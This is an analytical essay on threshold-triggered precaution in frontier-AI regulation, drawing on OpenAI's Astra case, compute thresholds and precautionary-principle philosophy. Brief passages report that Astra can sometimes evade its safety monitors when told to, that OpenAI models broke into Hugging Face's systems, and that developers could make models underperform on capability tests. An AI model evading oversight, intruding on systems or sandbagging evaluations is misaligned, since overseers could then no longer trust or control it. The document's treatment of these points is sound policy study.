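# Threshold-triggered precaution for frontier AI

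## What is threshold-triggered precaution?

Threshold-triggered precaution is an approach to regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose AI models. Developers may freely train and release models that stay below a stated threshold. Above it, they must meet extra conditions, and under some versions they must stop until they have met them. The trigger is whatever establishes that a model has crossed the threshold, such as a test result or a declaration by the developer. Supporters offer the approach as a middle way between strong precaution (the demand that regulators restrict an activity until someone shows it to be safe) and weak precaution (the claim that scientific uncertainty alone is no reason to postpone protective measures).

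In August 2026 OpenAI applied a rule of this type to Astra, a model it was still developing. The rule comes from its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

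On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level in Astra. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, but that its new safeguards were good enough for release. The model came out two days later. The threshold caused only part of the delay, because OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

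### The four parts of a threshold rule

Astra's case contains the four parts that any such rule needs. The first is a measured quantity, here the ability to attack computer systems. The second is a threshold, here the written definition of Critical. The third is a consequence for crossing the threshold. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model, and under the 2025 text it had to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. The fourth is a condition for lifting the restriction, here that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

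*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold with only the first three: a quantity, a value to compare it with, and closer regulatory scrutiny for whoever exceeds the value. That is enough for a rule that only adds scrutiny, because there is no pause to lift. A rule that holds a model back also has to state what would end the pause. Otherwise the pause either has no end or ends whenever the developer likes.

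The lifting condition is also the loosest part of OpenAI's rule. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a hardened browser, but the rule sets no number for "sufficiently minimize". The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, assesses whether the safeguards suffice, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI can also change the rule, and was rewriting the framework during the Astra episode because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

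### Capability evaluations and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests whether a model has a specified dangerous capability. OpenAI runs automated tests with warning scores set in advance, followed where needed by slower investigations by human experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can mean that the answers were in the model's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In the expert-led assessments, it built an attack that took control of a computer as soon as the browser opened a single file. Evidence from these assessments matters most, because the Critical threshold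 concerns unknown flaws in hardened systems and ExploitBench covers only known ones.

An evaluation can only show what the testers got the model to do. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse, gives them the best available tools, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what other people could get the model to do. This is why the company acted on August 7, when it had established only that it could not rule out the danger.

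Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had done something similar in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it can give people with a basic scientific background significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to Anthropic's report on the decision, Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some stand-in tasks. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but released it under the stricter safeguards anyway and said it might remove them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. The approach is precautionary because in both cases a developer took on restrictions before anyone had proved the danger.

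Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model without necessarily making it less capable. To reduce misuse, developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs with separate programs, watch for suspicious accounts, and limit access to the riskiest abilities. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would need to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse.

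Other safeguards address harm that Astra might do on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, describes monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, but also reports that Astra can sometimes evade such monitors when testers instruct it to try.

Developers also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's protections. For Opus 4, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. Because the weights are so large, copying them out under this limit would take a long time, giving the company a better chance of noticing.

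### Training compute, and the difference between screening and restricting

Governments have mostly set their thresholds in training compute, which is easier to count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). These thresholds are powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. Raising the exponent by one means ten times as much compute.

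In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark converted these numbers into dollars at 2024 prices. He assumed training on Nvidia H100 chips, which can each perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, at 40% efficiency. One chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations per hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes 34.7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour this costs $69 million, which Clark multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs. The table extends his calculation to 10^27 FLOP and adds the time that a cluster of 100,000 such chips would need if nothing went wrong.

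| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Cost, with allowance for failures | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.47 million | $10.4 million | a day and a half |
| 10^26 FLOP | 34.7 million | $104 million | two weeks |
| 10^27 FLOP | 347 million | $1.04 billion | just under five months |

A cluster of this size is realistic. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors.

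A high FLOP count shows that someone made a large investment of a kind that tends to produce capable models, but not whether the model is dangerous. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold, and the word "threshold" is used for two quite different kinds of rule. A screening threshold selects models for scrutiny, so the developer has to report the model, test it or answer questions about it, while a restricting threshold holds the model back.

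Both kinds are common outside AI, and Bommasani and colleagues give examples of each. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve, but reaching that size does not imply wrongdoing. US law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and a manufacturer whose toy fails the laboratory test cannot comply just by reporting the result.

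Most compute thresholds in AI law are screening thresholds, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold triggers restrictions. Under a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, developers who used more than 10^26 FLOP had to notify the government and share their test results. The European Union's AI Act requires developers who use more than 10^25 FLOP to evaluate their models and report serious incidents. They must also mitigate risks, so the Act goes somewhat beyond screening.

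Much of the argument about thresholds goes wrong because people confuse these. A common objection is that training compute predicts risk poorly. Bommasani and colleagues largely agree. They argue that regulators should not use compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look. The objection would be close to decisive against a law that banned every model above 10^26 FLOP, since the ban would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones. It is much weaker against a duty to run tests and submit the results. Under that duty, the developer of a false positive, meaning a harmless model that the threshold catches, has to do some testing and paperwork, whereas a restriction could cost it months of sales.

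Treating a threshold as only a screen answers just half of the objection, though, because the threshold can still miss a dangerous model (a false negative). If such a model uses less compute than the threshold, a screening rule lets it through just as a ban would, and nobody examines it. Compute and capability thresholds can also work in sequence, with the first determining which models developers must test and the second determining which models must wait.

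### How it differs from a moratorium and from regulation after harm

A general moratorium stops a whole class of work whether or not any test has found a danger, and a developer cannot end it by building better safeguards. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its protections. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei also said governments could slow AI development by limiting the computing power that goes into AI research or by blocking the training and deployment of new models until the matching safeguards exist. He was open to both but preferred the pauses tied to safeguards, because they give companies a reason to build safer technology.

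The incentive works only if developers can meet the condition. If nobody knows how to build an adequate safeguard, a restriction that lasts until one exists is a moratorium on everything above the threshold.

Under regulation after harm, courts award damages, agencies order recalls, and reporting systems collect accident reports so that regulators can learn from them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend such a reporting system for AI, partly because regulators would not have to list every possible harm in advance. But under a threshold rule, someone must name each dangerous capability before it has hurt anyone, and a danger that no one thought of will not trigger the rule.

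The argument for accepting this weakness is that some harms arrive too fast to respond to or cannot be undone. OpenAI accordingly makes "instantaneous or irremediable" harm one of its five criteria for tracking a capability. The others are that the harm is plausible, measurable, severe and not already achievable without frontier AI. Threshold-triggered precaution is a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, and a regulator would probably do better to watch for those and respond.

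### Origins and the if-then framework

The approach took shape in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea that companies should commit in advance to safeguards for particular levels of capability, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September. The US executive order with its 10^26 FLOP threshold followed in October, and the first version of OpenAI's framework in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published policies by December 2025, nine of which included capability thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea,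 described its general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. He calls it an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if they are not ready.

Karnofsky's detailed example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and fewer still would want to, so an adviser available to everyone could greatly increase the number of people capable of an attack. He pictures a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and no deep knowledge of the field. The model reaches the threshold (which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire") if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a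 catastrophically damaging weapon.

The developer must then put two safeguards in place. It may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice, and it may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Both are needed in this example because someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing, even if its refusals were perfect before. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before the model reaches the threshold.

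The hard part is finding out where a model stands. The ideal experiment would give ordinary people a laboratory and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. Nobody can run that, so Karnofsky goes down a ladder of substitutes:

- Participants could attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. This is informative but slow and expensive.
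- A human expert could play the part of a future model and advise novices over a chat service. The transcripts would show which steps are hardest, and researchers could build quick automated tests from them.
- Testers could simply ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. When Karnofsky wrote, most evaluations were of this type.

The question tests are useful because they are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser. Passing them does not show that a model is one, since answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, in which the developer must have the safeguards in place once test results indicate that the capability is near, rather than waiting for proof that it is present. This produces some false positives, and their number depends on how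 much easier the tests are than the task.

Karnofsky's main argument for the framework is political. People can support an if-then commitment without agreeing on when, or whether, dangerous capabilities will arrive. Those who expect them soon expect the commitment to bring serious safeguards soon, and those who expect them late or never expect it to require little more than running the tests. This is a good argument, but it assumes that both sides trust the tests. A pessimist may think that evaluations will miss the capability, and an optimist may think that easy tests with a generous buffer will restrict models that pose no danger. Karnofsky concedes to the pessimist that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has the capability, and that the framework may not be cautious enough for someone who thinks the risks are huge and imminent.

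He also expects voluntary promises to fail in the long run, when keeping them would mean giving up large commercial opportunities, and wants regulation to take over once companies have found out which practices work. In the meantime, he suggests that early commitments could include an escape clause letting a developer stop complying if a rival that ignores the rules came close to building more capable models. The clause makes the promise easier to make, but it also lets the restriction lapse when competition is most intense.

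## Does a threshold escape the choice between paralyzing and empty precaution?

The idea that thresholds offer a middle way is a reply to an older argument from environmental law. Critics of the precautionary principle say that neither its strong form nor its weak form helps a government decide anything, because the strong form forbids every option and the weak form repeats what reasonable people already accept.

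### The dilemma

The usual example of weak precaution is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The governments that adopted it agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This removes an excuse for doing nothing but leaves open which measures a government should take and how much evidence it needs first.

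In 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators met in Wisconsin and issued a statement that went further than Rio (Science and Environmental Health Network, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, 1998). They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. They also dropped Rio's requirements that the damage be serious or irreversible and the measures cost-effective.

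The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of both forms. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he calls the weak form a truism, though a useful one against people who demand proof before they will act. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure there was a problem. In a shorter version of the argument, the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein names the Wingspread Statement as an example of the strong form.

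He argues that the strong form gives no guidance, which differs from the familiar complaint that caution costs too much. Restrictions create risks too, so the principle condemns them as well. One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In 2001 the government was considering lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit was killing more than a hundred people a year. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells with even more arsenic in them. A regulator who must prevent every plausible harm can therefore neither keep the old limit nor adopt the new one.

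The same thing happens with AI. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, asks whether slowing AI research would help to prevent human extinction or would delay large improvements in the lives of millions. Both are plausible, so strong precaution requires a government both to slow the research and not to slow it. Weak precaution, by contrast, gives too little guidance. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, since the risk is not zero and uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Someone could accept this argument and still not know whether to vote for a testing requirement or a worldwide ban.

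Sachs (2011) defends strong precaution in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, arguing that shifting the burden of proof to firms makes them research the risks of what they sell. This benefit is probably larger in AI, where the developer knows far more about a new model than anyone else does. But as Sunstein remarks, everything depends on what the firm has to prove. No developer could prove that a general-purpose model is harmless. If the developer has to prove something less, somebody must decide how much less, which means choosing a threshold.

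### How a threshold fills in the blanks

The philosopher Neil Manson noticed that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts: a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. Each version calls for a particular precaution when an activity could cause a particular kind of harm and the evidence for it meets a given standard. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls these parts the tripod and specifies each one according to the problem.

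Holden Karnofsky's rule about weapons advice, from his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, fits this form easily. The table shows it beside the two declarations.

| Rule | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty, with no minimum | Cost-effective measures, unnamed |
| Wingspread Statement | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if cause and effect are partly unproven | Precautionary measures, unnamed |
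| Karnofsky's rule | Release of a catastrophically damaging weapon by a non-expert | Test results at or near a stated level of capability | Named safeguards, and no deployment or storage without them |

The argument that a rule like Karnofsky's escapes the dilemma then has five premises:

1. Strong precaution paralyzes because it asks for so little evidence that every option, including restriction, counts as a threat.
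2. Weak precaution is empty because it names neither a remedy nor a minimum of evidence.
3. A threshold rule restricts a model only when a stated test gives a stated result, so most models stay free. (This is a reply to the charge of paralysis.)
4. The rule states in advance what the developer must do when that happens. (This is a reply to the charge of emptiness.)
5. The harm done by the restriction does not itself meet the rule's harm and knowledge conditions. (This is also a reply to the charge of paralysis.)

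If all five are true, the rule can tell a developer what to do without also forbidding it.

The reply to the charge of emptiness works as long as someone specifies the remedy. Karnofsky points out that Google DeepMind's 2024 framework defined dangerous levels of capability but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards each level required. Such a rule has a precise trigger but gives little more guidance than Principle 15 on what to do next. OpenAI's loosely worded condition for releasing a Critical model has some of the same weakness.

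A threshold alone does not answer the objection that precaution is paralyzing. Sunstein's version of strong precaution already includes one, since he assumes, to avoid absurdity, that a risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility before the principle applies. His objection still holds. Steel explains that a minimum standard of evidence excludes fanciful threats, but the principle still contradicts itself whenever the harms of the precaution meet the same standard. The reply to paralysis therefore depends heavily on premise 5, which defenders of thresholds tend to leave unstated.

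### When the restriction does harm

Steel's own answer is a principle of proportionality with two tests. The consistency test requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also be a reason to reject it. The efficiency test favors the cheaper of the precautions that pass.

Steel's main example is climate change, according to Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Climate change could severely harm many millions of people, which Steel counts as a catastrophe. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, but he does not count that loss as a catastrophe. A rule that restricts whatever might lead to catastrophe is therefore a reason to adopt the tax and not a reason to reject it.

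The same consistency test can be applied to OpenAI's rule for cyberattacks because the company defined severe harm in numbers. A short restriction passes, since holding back one model for a few weeks is very unlikely to kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. An indefinite restriction could fail. Holding back all models of that strength for ten years, for example, might do that much harm if they would have sped up medical research or found the flaws in hospital software before criminals did.

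The knowledge condition is harder to apply consistently. OpenAI paused work on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. But nobody can rule out that a model kept off the market would have prevented the next disaster, so the same standard would also count against the pause. For the standard to be consistent, "cannot rule out" must be read more narrowly, to mean that testers looked for a particular capability and got results close to the threshold. OpenAI had such results for Astra. It is hard to imagine equally specific evidence that a month's delay would be dangerous.

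Manson objects that Steel never defines "catastrophic" and gives no way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. OpenAI's figures provide a definition, but they offer a comparison only by listing thousands of deaths alongside hundreds of billions of dollars. Different figures would change which delays count as catastrophic.

Other philosophers have tried to avoid the contradiction without weighing the harms of precaution. Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only against the danger it is aimed at. Giving a surgical patient antibiotics is a precaution against infection, even if it also helps resistant bacteria spread. Company policies work somewhat like this, because a cyber threshold measures the harm a model could do to computer systems, not the harm a delay would cause. Steel replies that nobody has a good reason to ignore a plausible and serious harm just because a rule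 is about something else, and he is surely right about governments.

A second attempt to escape this choice rests on the common view that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to help. Steel replies that regulating is itself an action by the government, so any harm a regulation causes falls under the stronger duty. This reply is weaker against a company that decides not to release its own model, because the company is only refraining from acting. The distinction may therefore give some support to voluntary commitments, but not to laws.

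### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Unlike a delay, some catastrophes are permanent. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this difference gives even someone who cares only about average results a reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher's example was a natural area that a planner could develop now or later but never restore. If the planner expects to learn more about what the area is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, called option value, because the planner can still act on what they learn. A calculation that treats the decision as now or never omits option value, and so makes development look better than it is.

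Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model is safe and publishing it brings a gain of 20, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and publishing it brings a loss of 100. Publishing today then has an expected value of 18 − 10 = 8. Now suppose that a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is safe, but the delay would reduce the gain from 20 to 15. The developer would publish only a safe model, for an expected value of 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. Waiting is therefore better by 5.5, even though publishing today also has a positive expected value.

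But if the year of testing teaches the developer nothing and it publishes anyway, the expected value falls to 13.5 − 10 = 3.5, and the delay has only done harm. So option value supports a pause only if someone does research during it. It also favors a stricter threshold for publishing weights than for offering a model through the developer's own servers, since the developer can switch off its servers.

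People can correct some risks later but not others, which weakens Sunstein's claim that there are risks on every side. But precaution can also cause irreversible losses. A patient may die waiting for a drug, and a developer may never regain a lead that it lost during a pause. Whoever sets the rule still has to judge which option would cause more irreversible loss.

### Choosing the line

Even if a threshold rule passes the consistency test, somebody still has to decide where the threshold goes. A critic can say that this brings back the old dilemma, because a low enough threshold restricts nearly everything and a high enough one never restricts anything.

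A threshold can be set too low or too high, but neither error is quite what Sunstein described. A regulator who follows strong precaution cannot act at all, because the principle forbids every option, including restriction. A regulator whose threshold is much too low has a clear but bad instruction, and people can see the harm it does and raise the threshold. Bad settings at both ends also don't show that every setting between them is bad, just as speed limits aren't incoherent because they can be too low or too high.

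I think the objection is right about something else, though.

 

Precaution cannot determine where to set the threshold. Some doubt always remains, so "be careful when in doubt" is a reason to lower the threshold wherever it stands. Setting it requires comparing the harm from false positives with the harm from false negatives. Karnofsky acknowledges skipping this comparison. He assumes for the sake of his example that some version of the commitment does more good than harm, and says that the balance depends on which weapons count as catastrophic. Most people would grant him that assumption for a model that could help amateurs build biological weapons, but a critic of a broader rule would not.

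Manson raises the further difficulty that precaution can enter the same decision several times. For example, scientists write a cautious report about a genetically modified crop, and regulators then assess it under a cautious rule, which they chose because their government favors caution. AI developers similarly add caution at several steps when they give the model the best available tools, use tests that are easier than the real task, and act before the results reach the threshold. Each step is defensible, but if three steps each build in a safety factor of two, the restriction begins at an eighth of the stated danger, and someone who reads only the written threshold will not know this.

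Sunstein says that the main task in putting weak precaution into practice is to match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. This series of thresholds closely resembles a system in which a compute threshold leads to testing and a capability threshold leads to restrictions. Threshold-triggered precaution is probably best understood as weak precaution that specifies which evidence leads to which response. It is less of a third position than its supporters suggest, but it supplies the detail that Sunstein found missing from weak precaution.

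### A working example from fisheries

Fisheries managers have used rules like this for decades. The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement covers fish that migrate long distances or move between national waters and the high seas. It includes the weak principle, which bars governments from using a lack of adequate scientific information as a reason to postpone conservation measures. It also requires them to set reference points for each stock and decide beforehand what they will do if the stock reaches one.

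The agreement has two kinds of reference point: a target, which managers aim for, and a limit, which marks the edge of what is biologically safe. Managers must keep the risk of crossing the limit very low and act when a stock is in danger of falling below it. Where data are poor, they set a provisional reference point by analogy with a better-known stock, monitor the fishery more closely, and revise the number as they learn more.

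The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises governments on North Atlantic fish stocks, uses a formula for many of them. When the weight of spawning fish is at or above a trigger level, the council recommends the normal fishing rate. Below that level, it reduces the rate in proportion. Suppose the trigger is 100,000 tonnes and boats normally take 20% of the stock each year. At 100,000 tonnes, the catch is 20,000 tonnes. If the stock falls to 50,000 tonnes, the rate drops to 10% and the catch to 5,000 tonnes, so halving the stock cuts the catch by three quarters.

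This rule neither forbids fishing nor waits for a collapse, so precaution doesn't have to be either paralyzing or empty. Because the response is gradual, the exact trigger also matters less. If the trigger should have been 95,000 tonnes, managers have cut the catch slightly too early. The same mistake would do much more harm under a rule that goes straight from no restriction to a complete halt.

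The choice of threshold still matters a great deal in some cases. Canada closed its northern cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992, after the stock collapsed. In 2023 government scientists used older data to recalculate the limit below which they class the stock as critical. The new limit was lower, which put the stock above it, and the government reopened the commercial fishery the next year.

AI regulators would have a harder job than fisheries regulators. Fisheries scientists have long records of catches and a theory connecting a stock's size to its ability to recover, but nobody has a comparable theory connecting a test score to the probability of an attack. A fish stock can also grow back when boats catch less, whereas a pause in AI doesn't make a dangerous model less capable, so developers have to use the time to build safeguards.

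### Is such a rule coherent?

Sunstein's argument concerns the harms on each side of a decision. The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more abstract one in 2006, that precaution conflicts with basic principles of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out Peterson's strongest version, which combines four conditions:

- **Precaution:** if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a catastrophe, choose the other, provided that the two catastrophes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
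- **Trade-offs:** if a good outcome becomes less likely relative to a merely acceptable one, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance:** if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
- **Ordering:** it is possible to rank all the acts consistently from best to worst.

Peterson proved that no one can satisfy all four conditions at once. He concluded that we must give up precaution, at least as a rule for choosing between actions. His precautionary condition already contains two thresholds, one for risks too small to count and one for differences too small to matter, so adding a threshold is not enough to avoid his result.

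Boyer-Kassem rejects several of the premises. He objects that the proof requires a complete list of possible outcomes, while precaution matters most when there may be surprises, such as the discovery that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer. This objection is of little use to defenders of AI thresholds, because their rules apply only to capabilities that someone has already named, which is the kind of case the proof covers. He also argues that the trade-off condition is false, because catastrophes are so different from ordinary losses that no amount of ordinary benefit can make up for them.

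Stewart responds by proving a similar result from much weaker assumptions. He drops dominance and ordering, and he does not assume that people can compare every pair of outcomes. He replaces Peterson's trade-off condition with the assumption that there is at least one case in which it is acceptable to choose an option with a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe. The precautionary condition rules out any such case, so it directly contradicts this assumption. The central question is therefore whether any benefit could ever justify a noticeable increase in the risk of catastrophe.

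Existing threshold rules do escape the choice between paralyzing and empty precaution. OpenAI released Astra after deciding that safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk, without claiming to have removed it. A rule that can be lifted on those terms accepts some chance of catastrophe for the sake of the model's benefits, so it is not the rule that Peterson refuted. Whoever writes such a rule can no longer say that avoiding catastrophe comes before everything else, and must explain how much remaining risk is acceptable.

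Stephen Gardiner limits precaution to cases where it is plainly reasonable. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following maximin everywhere would be absurdly timid. In Steel's summary, Gardiner applies it only when four conditions hold: nobody knows anything about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe, it requires giving up very little, and every alternative might lead to catastrophe.

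This is coherent, but Steel thinks it is nearly trivial, since almost any sensible rule would recommend a cheap precaution that is certain to work. Sunstein makes the same complaint in *Laws of Fear* (2005), although he also defends a principle of his own for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. AI restrictions do not fit Gardiner's conditions well, because a delay can cost a developer a lot of money and safeguards sometimes fail. A duty to run tests is cheap enough to come closer, but testing prevents a catastrophe only if somebody acts on the results.

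The condition about unknown probabilities may also be unnecessary. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) instead bases precaution on giving bad outcomes extra weight, even when their probabilities are known. On that view, a threshold rule would still be justified once scientists could estimate the risk.

Stewart's own proposal is to weigh costs and benefits first and apply precaution afterwards. The decision-maker starts with the range of probabilities that the evidence allows, keeps every option that has the best expected result for at least one of them, and then uses a cautious rule to choose among those options. The table shows this method applied to an invented decision in which immediate release is worth 10, release after adding safeguards is worth 8, a ban is worth 0, and a catastrophe subtracts 1,000. The safeguards reduce the chance of catastrophe by 90%.

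| Option | Expected value if the risk without safeguards is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 9 | 0 | −90 |
| Release with safeguards | 7.9 | 7 | −2 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the evidence allows a risk of catastrophe anywhere from 0.1% to 1%, releasing now is best at the low end and releasing with safeguards is best at the high end. The ban is never best, so the first step eliminates it, although plain maximin would have chosen it as the only option with no chance of catastrophe. The second step applies caution to the remaining options and selects release with safeguards, whose expected value never falls below 7. Supporters of threshold rules therefore get the result they want without contradiction. But if the evidence allows a risk as high as 10%, the first step keeps the ban and the second selects it. Two people can therefore follow the same coherent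 procedure and disagree completely about AI because they take different probabilities seriously.

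## What should the threshold measure?

Ideally, a threshold would measure risk directly. A government would set the highest chance of catastrophe it could accept and hold back any model that exceeded it. But people often disagree about how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, so legislators and companies have usually chosen something easier to observe. The main alternatives are a model's capabilities, the compute used to train it, and features of the company behind it, such as revenue or research spending.

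In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible measures by how closely they track risk, how easy they are to measure, how easy they are to evade, and whether outsiders can check them. The first three rows of the table largely follow their ratings. The last row covers the kind of threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025).

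| Measure | How to measure it | When the developer knows it | Who can check it | How to game it | How closely it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | Scenarios, incident data and expert judgment | At any time, as a forecast | Assessors who redo the estimate | Choose optimistic assumptions | Closely, if the estimate is good |
| Capabilities | Tests on the model | During and after training | Testers with access to the model | Choose easy tests, or make the model do badly on them | Fairly closely |
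| Training compute | Arithmetic from the model's design or from chip use | Before training | Companies that rent out the chips | Difficult without making the model worse | Loosely |
| Revenue or research spending | Company accounts and budgets | Before the year begins, as a plan | Auditors | Split the company up | Very loosely for any one model |

### Estimated risk

A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death for a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

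Limits like these would have two advantages for AI. They would put different dangers on the same scale, so a company could notice that it was accepting ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. They would also settle in advance how much risk is acceptable, which matters because a company that already has a finished model and a risk estimate has a strong incentive to decide that the estimate is low enough.

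The risk from frontier AI is hard to estimate. Aviation regulators have long accident records and understand how aircraft fail. AI has caused few disasters to learn from, so estimates depend on expert judgment and models of what might happen. The relevant information is also divided between developers, who know what their systems can do and how customers use them, and governments, which know more about terrorist groups and weak points in infrastructure.

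A company can also exploit the uncertainty to produce the low estimate it wants. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different stages of an attack, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it. This makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the overall estimate.

Even if everyone agreed on the estimate, they would still have to choose the limit. Limits in other industries offer little guidance because they vary so widely. In one survey, the limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranged from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year. They would also have to decide what to compare a model with. If they count only the risk that a new model adds to what already exists, which seems reasonable, each developer can conclude that its own model adds almost nothing by assuming that its rivals are about to release something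 just as dangerous.

For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions about AI but not to settle them.

### Capabilities

Companies use capability thresholds more than any other type in their safety policies, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Testers can find out whether a model can write working cyberattacks without estimating how many people would use it to launch one. Because the test leaves out that estimate, its result is a weaker measure of risk, which also depends on how many attackers there are and how well their targets defend themselves.

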